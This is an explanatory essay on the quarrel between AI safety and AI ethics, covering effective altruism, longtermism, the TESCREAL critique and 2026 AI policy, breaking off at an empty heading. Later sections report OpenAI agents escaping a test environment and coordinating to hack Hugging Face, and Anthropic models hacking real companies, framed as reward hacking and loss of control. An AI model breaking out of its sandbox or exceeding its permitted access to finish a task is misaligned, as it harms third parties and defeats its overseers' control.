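# Effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety advocacy: the dispute with AI ethics and the case for joining forces

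## The two communities and their names

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who warn about artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety focuses mainly on severe failures, misuse or loss of control of advanced systems, including the risk of human extinction. AI ethics focuses mainly on fairness, accountability, labour, rights and power in systems already in use, and on the harms they cause now, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers. Both communities distrust the companies that build AI and want regulation. But they have argued publicly for years, partly over which dangers matter most and partly over effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that much of AI safety grew out of.

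### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces it to an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that a passer-by should save a drowning child even if it ruins his clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so they should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Earlier ratings had looked at things like overhead and executive pay. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least 10 percent of their income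 to fight global poverty.

Effective altruism is linked to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a guide to the quarrel between the two communities, defines longtermism loosely as giving a person in the far future the same moral weight as a person alive today. That is only the first premise, and the rest of the argument is arithmetic. If 800 billion people will live in the future provided humanity survives (an invented figure, and a low one by longtermist standards), a measure that cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 8 billion future lives in expectation, roughly the number of people now alive. A sceptic can reject the equal weight, or accept it and doubt that anybody knows whether a given measure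 changes the probability by one point or not at all.

Longtermists therefore give great weight to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Two writers tied this idea to AI. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the "paperclip maximizer" in a 2003 paper, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. In this thought experiment, a machine pursues making paperclips so single-mindedly that it uses up everything else, including people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and an online community called rationalism, devoted to reasoning with evidence and probabilities, grew up around his writing. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* summarises the two men's positions. Bostrom holds that superintelligence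 (AI far beyond human ability) could turn out so well or so badly that making it safe must come first, while Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and kill everyone.

Rationalism and effective altruism share many members and ideas, and outsiders often treat them as one movement. AFP places Yudkowsky in the rationalist movement, while KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, lists him as a well-known effective altruist. Effective altruism is also not the same as longtermism. Global poverty and factory-farmed animals remain major causes for effective altruists alongside catastrophic risk, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a post on the movement's own forum, described the effective altruists in its sample as seemingly lukewarm about longtermism. This description was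 based mainly on two questions, one about the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and one about whether those causes should be its main focus.

### AI safety

For years most academics ignored the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that they had regarded it as "very fringe". Part of the reason was that machine-learning researchers could not run experiments on a thought experiment about paperclips. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave them problems they could experiment on. (Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, now heads the AI company Anthropic.) The paper is about accidents, meaning cases in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful, unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning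 robot.

The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box will knock over the vase in its way (a negative side effect), and one that earns reward for an office free of visible mess may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often, which the paper calls the problem of scalable oversight. For example, the robot should bin sweet wrappers and put stray phones aside, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. Finally, the learning may go wrong even when the objective is right. The robot may experiment by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket (a failure of safe exploration), or apply habits learned in the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

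The treatment of side effects is a fair example of the field's method. Designers could penalise a robot for changing a room, measuring change as the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀, but the robot would then also resist changes that happen naturally or that other people make. A better penalty compares the future under the robot's actions with the future in which it stays passive. This requires a definition of "passive", and simply stopping does not qualify if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues leave the problem open.

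Two remarks in the paper's introduction bear directly on the later quarrel. It says that its authors "strongly support" work on privacy, security and fairness, and that extreme scenarios about superintelligence are unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and can lead to needless speculation. Roytburg and Miller still read the paper as turning the philosophers' worries into engineering problems, and they trace the problem of side effects to the paperclip machine. Both readings can be right, because the authors may have learned from Bostrom even though their argument doesn't depend on him. The problems also apply well beyond imaginary robots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of them to real-world cases and looked for aspects of each case that the framework had missed.

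Much of the work now happens outside universities. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do a growing share of it, as do non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which mostly depend on donors with ties to effective altruism. (One of those donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) Some universities have centres for the work, including the one that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, and students are now keen on the field. But researchers who expect human-level AI within a few years have little patience with peer review. They post papers on the preprint server arXiv, or write on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Krueger once collected the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave for skipping the usual venues, including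 "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

### AI ethics

AI ethics has different origins. Bristow and colleagues trace it to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, to machine ethics, to critical theory, and to science and technology studies, the field that studies how societies and technologies shape each other. Roytburg and Miller divide its programme into fairness research, which looks for bias in data and models; accountability research, which examines what laws and institutions can hold someone responsible for a harm; and transparency research, which tries to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect.

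Suppose a program ranks job applicants after training on a firm's past hires. A safety researcher in the tradition of *Concrete Problems* would probably say that the designer specified the wrong objective, because resembling earlier hires is a poor proxy for doing the job well. An ethics researcher could agree, but would also ask why the earlier hires looked as they did, who chose them as the standard, and whether the firm should automate the decision at all. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the ethics community's best-known meeting, includes that last question among the research challenges in its self-description: "whether decisions should be outsourced to data- and code-driven computing systems".

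For its ninth edition, in Montréal, FAccT (2026) received a record 985 submissions, 21 percent more than the year before, and accepted 325. The largest group of accepted papers, 115, dealt with evaluations of systems and how people carry them out; 78 studied people's experiences with computing, and 40 came under the heading "power and practice". So the field measures things a good deal more than its reputation for critique suggests. The other main venue, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), has met since 2018, according to AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024), and its ninth edition is in Malmö in October 2026.

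AI ethics researchers appear to work mostly at universities. All six chairs of AIES 2026 do, as do three of the four programme chairs of FAccT 2026; the fourth is at Google Research. Conference chairs are a poor sample, though, and some of the field's best-known work came out of companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models.

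AI ethics conferences invite some safety research in their calls for papers. FAccT rules out work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", which would seem to exclude work on the paperclip machine, but it invites papers on value alignment, "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" and red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful behaviour before others find it. The call for the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES), in Malmö, goes further and lists "control, alignment, and scalable oversight" alongside labour relations and worker surveillance. Scalable oversight is one of the five problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Even so, Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five research collaborations stay within one community.

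### Why the names mislead

The dispute became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, asked AI companies in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but researchers who study AI's present harms objected that the letter prioritised speculative dangers over damage the industry was already doing. In a guide written in the aftermath, Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypes of the two camps that circulate in public debate, and use "Ethics" and "Alignment", with capitals, as shorthand for them.

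In the caricature, the Ethics community cares about social harms, blames them on prejudice and inequality, thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The Alignment community cares about extinction, which it sees as a technical problem of getting human goals into code. It thinks the excitement is justified and that competition and geopolitics limit developers' choices, and its motives come from effective altruism and longtermism.

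People on the ethics side accuse the safety side of assigning probabilities to catastrophe without evidence, and of being a narrow group of affluent, highly educated white men who mistake their own outlook for impartiality. They also argue that the focus on existential risk takes attention and money from present harms (the "distraction argument"). Some see a corrupt ideology behind that focus, for which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL. People on the safety side reply that their critics offer insults instead of arguments, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect", and that fixing biased algorithms while ignoring uncontrollable ones is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. People on both sides say they have been punished professionally for speaking up.

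The vocabulary makes the dispute worse. Calling one camp "ethics" suggests that the other has none, but longtermism, mistaken or not, is a position in moral philosophy about what we owe to future people. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that it is not a safety failure when police arrest a man because of a biased algorithm. "Alignment" can be a euphemism, as when someone calls a biased credit score merely misaligned. Ethics researchers also use "existential" for threats to the existence of a particular community, so the word's meaning differs between the camps.

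"Near term" and "long term" may be the worst pair of names. Bristow and colleagues point out that discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that loss of control could do serious harm within a decade. Events have since confirmed part of the second point, though the harm fell far short of extinction. KBIA reports that in the summer of 2026 swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human.

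Some of the disagreement would remain even if both communities changed their vocabulary. Bristow and colleagues say the two camps differ on a basic question, which is how likely people are to build autonomous agents that they cannot control. People who think the chance is substantial will find few causes as important, while those who think it negligible will see money spent on it as wasted and may question the motives of those who ask for more. The camps also weigh outcomes differently. According to their guide, safety research leans utilitarian and counts everyone's welfare, including that of future people, whereas ethics research leans towards giving priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens. This part of the guide comes close to the caricature it was meant to correct, because it assigns each camp a single view of the odds. The guide also relies on published statements rather than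 a survey, and it omits some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every attribution.

Using "effective altruist" as a synonym for "AI safety researcher" causes the most confusion. Many people in AI safety are neither effective altruists nor longtermists, and the concern doesn't require them to be. Someone who fears that AI may kill everyone within twenty years can object without a theory of the far future. KBIA keeps a separate category of "safetyists", among them the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and says that effective altruists generally fund the work while safetyists do it. That division doesn't hold up well, since KBIA's list of effective altruists includes Yudkowsky, whose institute does research.

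How people describe themselves is not much more reliable. Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, but KBIA says others consider him aligned with it. Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded the company. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. An accurate measure of the movement's influence would therefore count some people who don't accept the label, but not everyone who worries about catastrophe.

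The debate also includes accelerationists and the populist right. Accelerationists, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, want AI developed faster and oppose most restrictions on it. The populist right, whose best-known voice on AI is Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, distrusts the AI companies over jobs, child safety, political power and traditional values.

These people disagree about who shapes AI safety advocacy and how much of it would exist without effective altruism. They also disagree about whether AI safety and AI ethics should work together, given what the two communities think of each other.

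## The AI ethics case against effective altruism's influence

Timnit Gebru is the most prominent critic of effective altruism's role in AI. Her early research was on bias, and in 2018 she and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial facial-recognition systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women, according to *Warnings Ignored*, a 2026 profile of Gebru by She Writes AI. Google hired her in 2018, and her employment ended in 2020 after she refused to take her name off the disputed paper on language models. Time reports that Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works outside the big technology companies.

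Gebru and the critics who agree with her make several charges, and a reader can accept some without the others. For instance, someone may think a few donors have too much say over AI research and still find the story about eugenics unconvincing.

### Donors and the research agenda

Gebru set out the charge about money in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published in Wired in November 2022, soon after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried. Her argument starts with the belief of many effective altruists that the world's most pressing problem was to stop an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's) from exterminating humanity. By her account, they also thought AGI was probably inevitable, so they aimed to make it a good one, which she compares to creating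 "a benevolent god rather than a devil". This second belief is important to her argument because people who think nobody can stop AGI have a reason to build it themselves.

Gebru also names seven billionaires who had committed large sums to the cause, including Bankman-Fried, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. Musk, Thiel and others pledged $1 billion in 2015 to OpenAI, which promised that its AGI would benefit all of humanity. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives, had raised $704 million, most of it, she writes, from effective altruist billionaires. The movement spent smaller sums on recruitment, including grants to student groups, which wrote curricula and taught classes on AI safety at universities such as Stanford. Bankman-Fried's charity sponsored a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest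 machine-learning conferences. The workshop advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards, an amount Gebru had not seen in any academic discipline.

The last part of the argument is that competition over products weakened companies' precautions. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and other companies raced to build larger ones. OpenAI had stopped users from sharing photorealistic faces made with its image generator, but it dropped the restriction after a new rival, Stability AI, called such measures "paternalistic". Meta put Galactica, a model for summarising scientific papers, online and withdrew the demonstration three days later, after researchers got it to write about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Gebru concludes that money given in the name of safety helped start a race that makes AI more dangerous, above all for marginalised groups. Her counterexample is Te Hiku Media,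 which built language technology to revive te reo Māori, under a data licence that gives Māori priority in receiving the benefits.

In 2023, at an event hosted by the news site Truthdig, Gebru described the same history as a cycle in which people worried about one AI company kept founding the next. Musk and Thiel put money into DeepMind. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others became alarmed and founded OpenAI as an open alternative. Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and then announced an AI company of his own.

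She also thinks the philosophy appeals to rich donors because it lets them believe that saving humanity requires their intellect and money, without having to stop being billionaires or attend to a racial discrimination case in their own factory (her example is Musk's). This description is unfair to effective altruism, because Singer argues that the well-off should give things up for people alive now. It fits longtermist giving better, because a donor can meet the longtermist standard by paying only for work on extinction, without treating his own workers any differently.

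The Effective Altruism Forum reposted the Wired essay in full, but the discussion beneath it contains no point-by-point rebuttal. The poster proposed a database of "misinformation targeting EA". A commenter replied that tedious rebuttals would waste effective altruists' time, since careful readers would not fall for "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". Only one commenter addressed the essay's substance, accepting Gebru's evidence that existing AI systems harm marginalised communities but calling it an error to infer that safety research serves the financial interests of the investors who fund it. This commenter thought the best way to disprove her was to work on the harms she raises, such as the exploitation of data workers, propaganda and the concentration of power.

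The comment has a point, since Gebru shows who paid but not what the money changed. The movement's link to Anthropic is direct, but some of the other links she draws are weak. To tie OpenAI's founders to effective altruism, she cites talks that Thiel and Musk gave at the movement's conferences, and Musk's remark that longtermism was a "close match for my philosophy". Musk made that remark in 2022, seven years after OpenAI began. She names no tie between the movement and Meta or Stability AI, the companies in her two most vivid examples.

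But donors can steer a field without corrupting anyone in it. If a foundation pays for research on extinction but not on wage theft, only the first field grows. "Research priorities follow the funding", as Gebru puts it, and the forum's reply doesn't address this. Her account of how the companies started is also broadly right. It is harder to say whether they would be racing anyway, because Google and Microsoft had ordinary commercial reasons to want powerful AI.

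### Seven ideologies under one acronym

Gebru's other main argument, which she developed with Torres, is about ideas. Torres had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. The two treat effective altruism as one member of the family of seven ideologies that they call TESCREAL, and they argue that this family explains why companies are trying to build AGI at all. Their paper appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024, but Torres had already described the seven in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

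- Transhumanism is the project of re-engineering people into "posthumans", who might live forever, have new senses or be far more intelligent. Torres calls it the backbone of the bundle.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It has mostly dissolved into the others.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technology, perhaps through AI that keeps improving itself, will soon change faster than people can comprehend.
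- Cosmism, in its modern form, adds the uploading of minds, the settlement of space and the re-engineering of the universe itself. Its main exponent is Ben Goertzel, who gave AGI its name.
- Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong.
- Effective altruism is, for Torres, roughly what happens when rationalists turn from improving their reasoning to improving their morals.
- Longtermism grew out of effective altruism and ties the other themes together in one account of what the future should be.

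Gebru and Torres created the acronym partly for convenience, because each time they mentioned Nick Bostrom they had to explain that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, knew Goertzel well, ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and helped to found longtermism. Other people needed similar explanations. Gebru and Torres also claim that each ideology arose from earlier ones and that the same people moved between them. Torres compares the ideologies to suburban sprawl, in which several towns have grown together and nobody can find the borders.

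They also see a shared vision of the future, in which technology brings abundance, immortality and trillions of posthumans among the stars. In their view, Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to kill everyone, and the accelerationist Marc Andreessen, who expects it to cure diseases, want much the same future and disagree mainly about how likely they are to get it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, quotes Torres as calling the accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions "more or less identical".

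Torres worries most that longtermist arithmetic could justify extreme measures. Bostrom once estimated that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people, while about 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty. On Bostrom's estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by just one part in 10^48 saves 10^58 × 10^−48 = 10^10 lives in expectation. That is ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, from a change in risk too small to detect. Torres asks what, if anything, would be ruled out in protecting a paradise on this scale. Torres's main example is Yudkowsky, who supported air strikes on data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that enough should survive to rebuild a population.

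The fullest reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism. Brennan, who is close to the movement, concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises that outsiders may not notice: that human minds are not special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both take voting and free speech for granted. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that everyone in such a conversation believes in all the TESCREAL ideologies. Effective altruists quite often worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism.

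Torres's definition makes this mistake easy, because a "TESCREAList" is anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. A woman who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and reads LessWrong therefore qualifies, whatever she thinks about uploading minds. The family tree is also flawed, because GiveWell dates from 2007 and Torres dates LessWrong to 2009. The two movements certainly influenced each other later, but effective altruism did not simply come from rationalists turning to ethics.

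On the arithmetic, Brennan answers that people who reorganise their lives around AI risk don't rely on minute probabilities. They generally expect advanced AI well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial. Philosophers call an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else "Pascal's mugging", and mostly treat it as a paradox to be solved. Brennan is probably right about most people who reorganise their lives this way. But Gebru remembers somebody telling her, more than ten years before the 2023 event, that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence mattered most, because so many people would live in the future. One conversation proves little, but the argument was evidently being used outside academic philosophy.

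Brennan also admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on the conclusions of moral philosophy, and that they struggle to give a principle for refusing to act on the monstrous ones, which they call "getting off the crazy train". So Torres has identified a real weakness. Torres can point to Bankman-Fried as evidence that it has led to extreme acts. He went into finance to earn money for charity after talking to William MacAskill, and went on to commit an enormous fraud. Brennan replies that effective altruists condemned the fraud and that all large movements contain wrongdoers. Brennan adds that the movement's big funders divide their money between people alive now and future generations, which a strict follower of the 10^58 argument would not do.

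Yudkowsky's remarks about air strikes are a weaker example than they seem. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky was defending a hypothetical treaty that would permit strikes on countries building AI, and governments have weighed other dangers against the risk of nuclear war since 1945. Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan doubts that anybody could enforce it without some threat of force, so Torres has the same problem, though that does not make the strikes any wiser. But Brennan goes too far in concluding that the whole dispute is about what utopia should look like, because Gebru's complaints about stolen data and traumatised workers have nothing to do with utopia.

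### The link to eugenics

Eugenics was the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Torres distinguishes two waves of it. In the first, early in the twentieth century, eugenicists wanted to change the population over generations by having people with "desirable" traits have more children and people with "undesirable" ones have fewer. The second followed the arrival of genetic engineering in the 1970s, which raised the prospect of altering individuals directly. Torres traces transhumanism to first-wave eugenicists who asked why they should stop at the best possible human instead of creating something better than human. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

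Gebru told the Truthdig audience that eugenics had been her main interest in the project from the start. She had expected only undertones and was surprised by how directly eugenics was connected to AGI. Then she read the first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited, and his writings on cosmism, and concluded that he wanted to create AGI to create posthumans. She and Torres argue in their paper that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that this tradition's racism, classism and ableism persist in the movement and end up in its products.

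Torres cites individual cases as evidence that these attitudes persist. Bostrom sent a racist email about intelligence to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. He later apologised for using a slur but, by Torres's account, did not withdraw the claim about race. In his published work, Bostrom listed as a possible existential risk a future in which less intelligent people have more children until the species becomes "less brainy but more fertile". Torres also cites a former effective altruist's report in Vox that leaders of the movement had tested a system for scoring members that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

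The obvious objection is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation and regression. Researchers now use both to detect racial bias in algorithms, and nobody thinks Galton's views taint their results. The history is also less tidy than the paper suggests. John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed in 1955 to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence, two years before Huxley's essay and decades before there was an organised transhumanist movement. Gebru answers that AI has had eugenicist undertones since McCarthy's day. If so, the charge applies to the whole field of AI, not specifically to effective altruism.

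Intellectual ancestry also doesn't show what people believe today. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper, presents the seven ideologies as the reason companies want AGI. But Globaia warns in the notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI don't realize they are anywhere near them. The paper seems best read with the same caution. It may explain how AGI became a respectable goal, but it doesn't show what a particular safety researcher thinks about disabled people.

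Torres's individual cases don't depend on the movement's ancestry, because they concern people who are still influential. If a movement's leaders score its members by IQ, that will affect whom they hire and whose objections they hear. Outsiders are entitled to ask about it, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

The paper also makes an engineering argument that would hold even if its history were wrong. The abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, says that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application by standard methods, but that an undefined system "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". An engineer can test software that reads chest X-rays because it has a list of conditions to find, a known population of patients and an error rate to beat. Nobody can specify the equivalent for a machine that is supposed to do anything.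 Companies do test their general-purpose models for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, so "cannot" is too strong if it means that testing reveals nothing. But a model that passes these tests may still fail in a situation its makers never imagined. Testing can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Many AI safety researchers would accept this argument even if they have no quarrel with Bostrom.

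### Warnings as publicity

Besides arguing that extinction warnings are a distraction, Gebru objects that they help the companies that issue them. A company that says its product might end the world may also be telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warnings may also lead people to discuss the machine as an agent with plans, and so to ask what it will do next rather than what the company did. She Writes AI quotes Gebru as saying, "When you talk about something so powerful that it has its own agency ..."

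Her example in 2023 was OpenAI. When its executives announced a large group to keep superintelligence under control, workers in Kenya had been filtering disturbing text out of ChatGPT. One of them said five months of the work had affected him so badly that he lost his family.

Gebru has also applied the argument to the events of 2026. In September the Argentine news site MDZ reported her views in *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo* ("why the apocalyptic talk about AI is a smokescreen"). According to the report, she thinks OpenAI uses advanced mathematical results to impress ordinary people and spread the false idea that superintelligence has arrived, and that politicians then react to press releases without consulting expert mathematicians. She says the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps getting shorter, which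 produces badly drafted laws. She also blames the companies' possible stock-market flotations for the haste. The same month, *Superintelligenz oder Hype* (2026), in the German magazine t3n, reported that Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender were warning against the "breathless" excitement about superintelligence. Bender co-wrote the language-model paper behind Gebru's departure from Google and published a book on AI hype with the sociologist Alex Hanna in 2025.

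An episode later that autumn closely fits Gebru's description. A mathematician at Anthropic announced that he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, working with the company's Claude model. About a week later, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. The site took his post as an implicit reaction to the announcement. The same day, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders joined her. Independent mathematicians had still not given a verdict on the proof.

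However, the end of the sequence doesn't fit well with the theory that such warnings are advertising, because Ansari took Wang's warning as a reason to shut down what Wang's company is building. An executive who only wanted publicity would have chosen a safer message. Still, a company may be willing to alarm legislators in order to convince investors that its technology is powerful. Wang also addressed his appeal to the industry and, in the remarks that Common Dreams reports, asked for no law, which would support a critic who thinks companies risk little by issuing such warnings. But he did ask the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable, the same assumption Gebru had complained about in 2022.

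The publicity argument doesn't apply to people with no product to sell. Ansari and Sanders were also responding to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He may be badly wrong, but he is not raising capital. A company's warning about its own product is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and it is more useful to look at what people with no financial stake think and why.

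The argument about responsibility is stronger, as the Hugging Face break-in illustrates. DT Next's *AI hype*, a commentary in an Indian newspaper from August 2026, objects to describing the event as an agent "going rogue", because the phrase shifts blame from OpenAI's engineering to the technology. OpenAI had given its models a test, the models looked for security holes because that helped them solve it, and the supposedly sealed environment had one. Similarly, when a car's brakes fail, investigators question the manufacturer.

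The commentary is less convincing when it plays down the danger. It argues that today's models do not learn while they run and have no goals beyond the ones people give them. Even if both points are true, OpenAI's models still broke into another company's systems, which they had not been asked to do, because it helped them with their task. This is close to what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called reward hacking in 2016, and it doesn't require a model that learns while it runs or has goals of its own. OpenAI's security failed, and OpenAI also lost control of its models. Stressing the loss of control need not excuse the company for the security failure.

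### Who the safety researchers are

Some critics also object to who the researchers are. Gebru described effective altruism in Wired as "overwhelmingly white male", and later called the founders of OpenAI a "really homogeneous group". The objection is partly about fairness in hiring, but also about which dangers researchers notice. People tend to notice the dangers they can imagine happening to them, so a man whom the police are unlikely to stop may never think of a false match in a face-recognition system as a safety failure. Gebru says, for example, that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his. Torres gives a similar reason for leaving longtermism, saying that reading scholars who were not white men made its vision of the future look impoverished.

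A group's make-up can explain what it overlooks, but it doesn't make the group's claims false. If twenty similar men say a bridge will fall, someone should inspect the bridge, and perhaps also ask which other bridges the men never looked at. Brennan accepts that a group of similar people can overlook things, at least about the future of humanity, and wants to hear more from people who "didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

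The critics also see conflicts of interest, since much safety research depends on AI companies or on donors. Some of the donors Gebru lists had invested in Anthropic and also funded research on AI risk. Readers should know about such ties, but it isn't obvious which way they bias the results. A researcher who wants to please an investor in an AI company would presumably say that its models are safe. According to the publicity argument, the same researcher has a motive to exaggerate the danger. Both pressures may exist, but a critic who cites whichever one is convenient can discount any finding.

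Critics also point out that much AI safety research is not peer reviewed, whereas Gebru's 2021 paper on language models was. Referees catch errors and make authors answer people who don't share their assumptions, which is especially important in a field with few outsiders. But preprints are normal throughout machine learning, so AI safety differs less from the rest of the discipline than the criticism implies. The lack of hostile referees does more damage to forecasts, such as a prediction that AI will take over in 2030, than to experiments, because other researchers can rerun an experiment.

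Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, are the hardest people to explain in this part of the case. Neither came from effective altruism, and both have published in the usual journals for decades. Torres remembers longtermists struggling for years to get such people to take superintelligence seriously. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and suddenly become a full "doomer", and she traced Hinton's change of mind to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She called the belief a secular religion and wondered whether scientists adopt it to feel important. She also pointed out that experts disagree. Kyunghyun Cho, who once worked under Bengio, has blamed ideologies such as effective altruism for the talk of extinction.

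She may be right about how the two men changed their minds, since people often do so after talking to a friend. But this doesn't address their reasons. And if every outsider who becomes worried counts as another convert, no expert's agreement could be evidence that the worry is justified.

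## The accelerationist case against effective altruism's influence

Effective altruists, whom Gebru blames for helping to start the race towards AGI, are also blamed by accelerationists for trying to stop it. Accelerationists say that effective altruists exaggerated or invented the danger of AI, then used the alarm to demand rules that would let a few people decide how fast everyone else may develop it. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026, had been making versions of this charge since at least May 2025. Other officials took it up in September 2026, after a summer of calls for a slowdown and break-ins by AI agents.

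### July to September 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced bills on advanced AI in Congress. On 28 July some 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. By the end of the month Anthropic had admitted that its models had also hacked real companies, which the podcaster Liron Shapira discussed in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE*.

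Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post drew more than 170 million views. Four days later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the government and the AI companies to slow development together. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours.

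The campaign for a slowdown began before OpenAI's disclosure. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, includes a photograph of a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July, ten days earlier. So the activists were ready to use the incident, but the incident itself came from OpenAI.

### The administration's response

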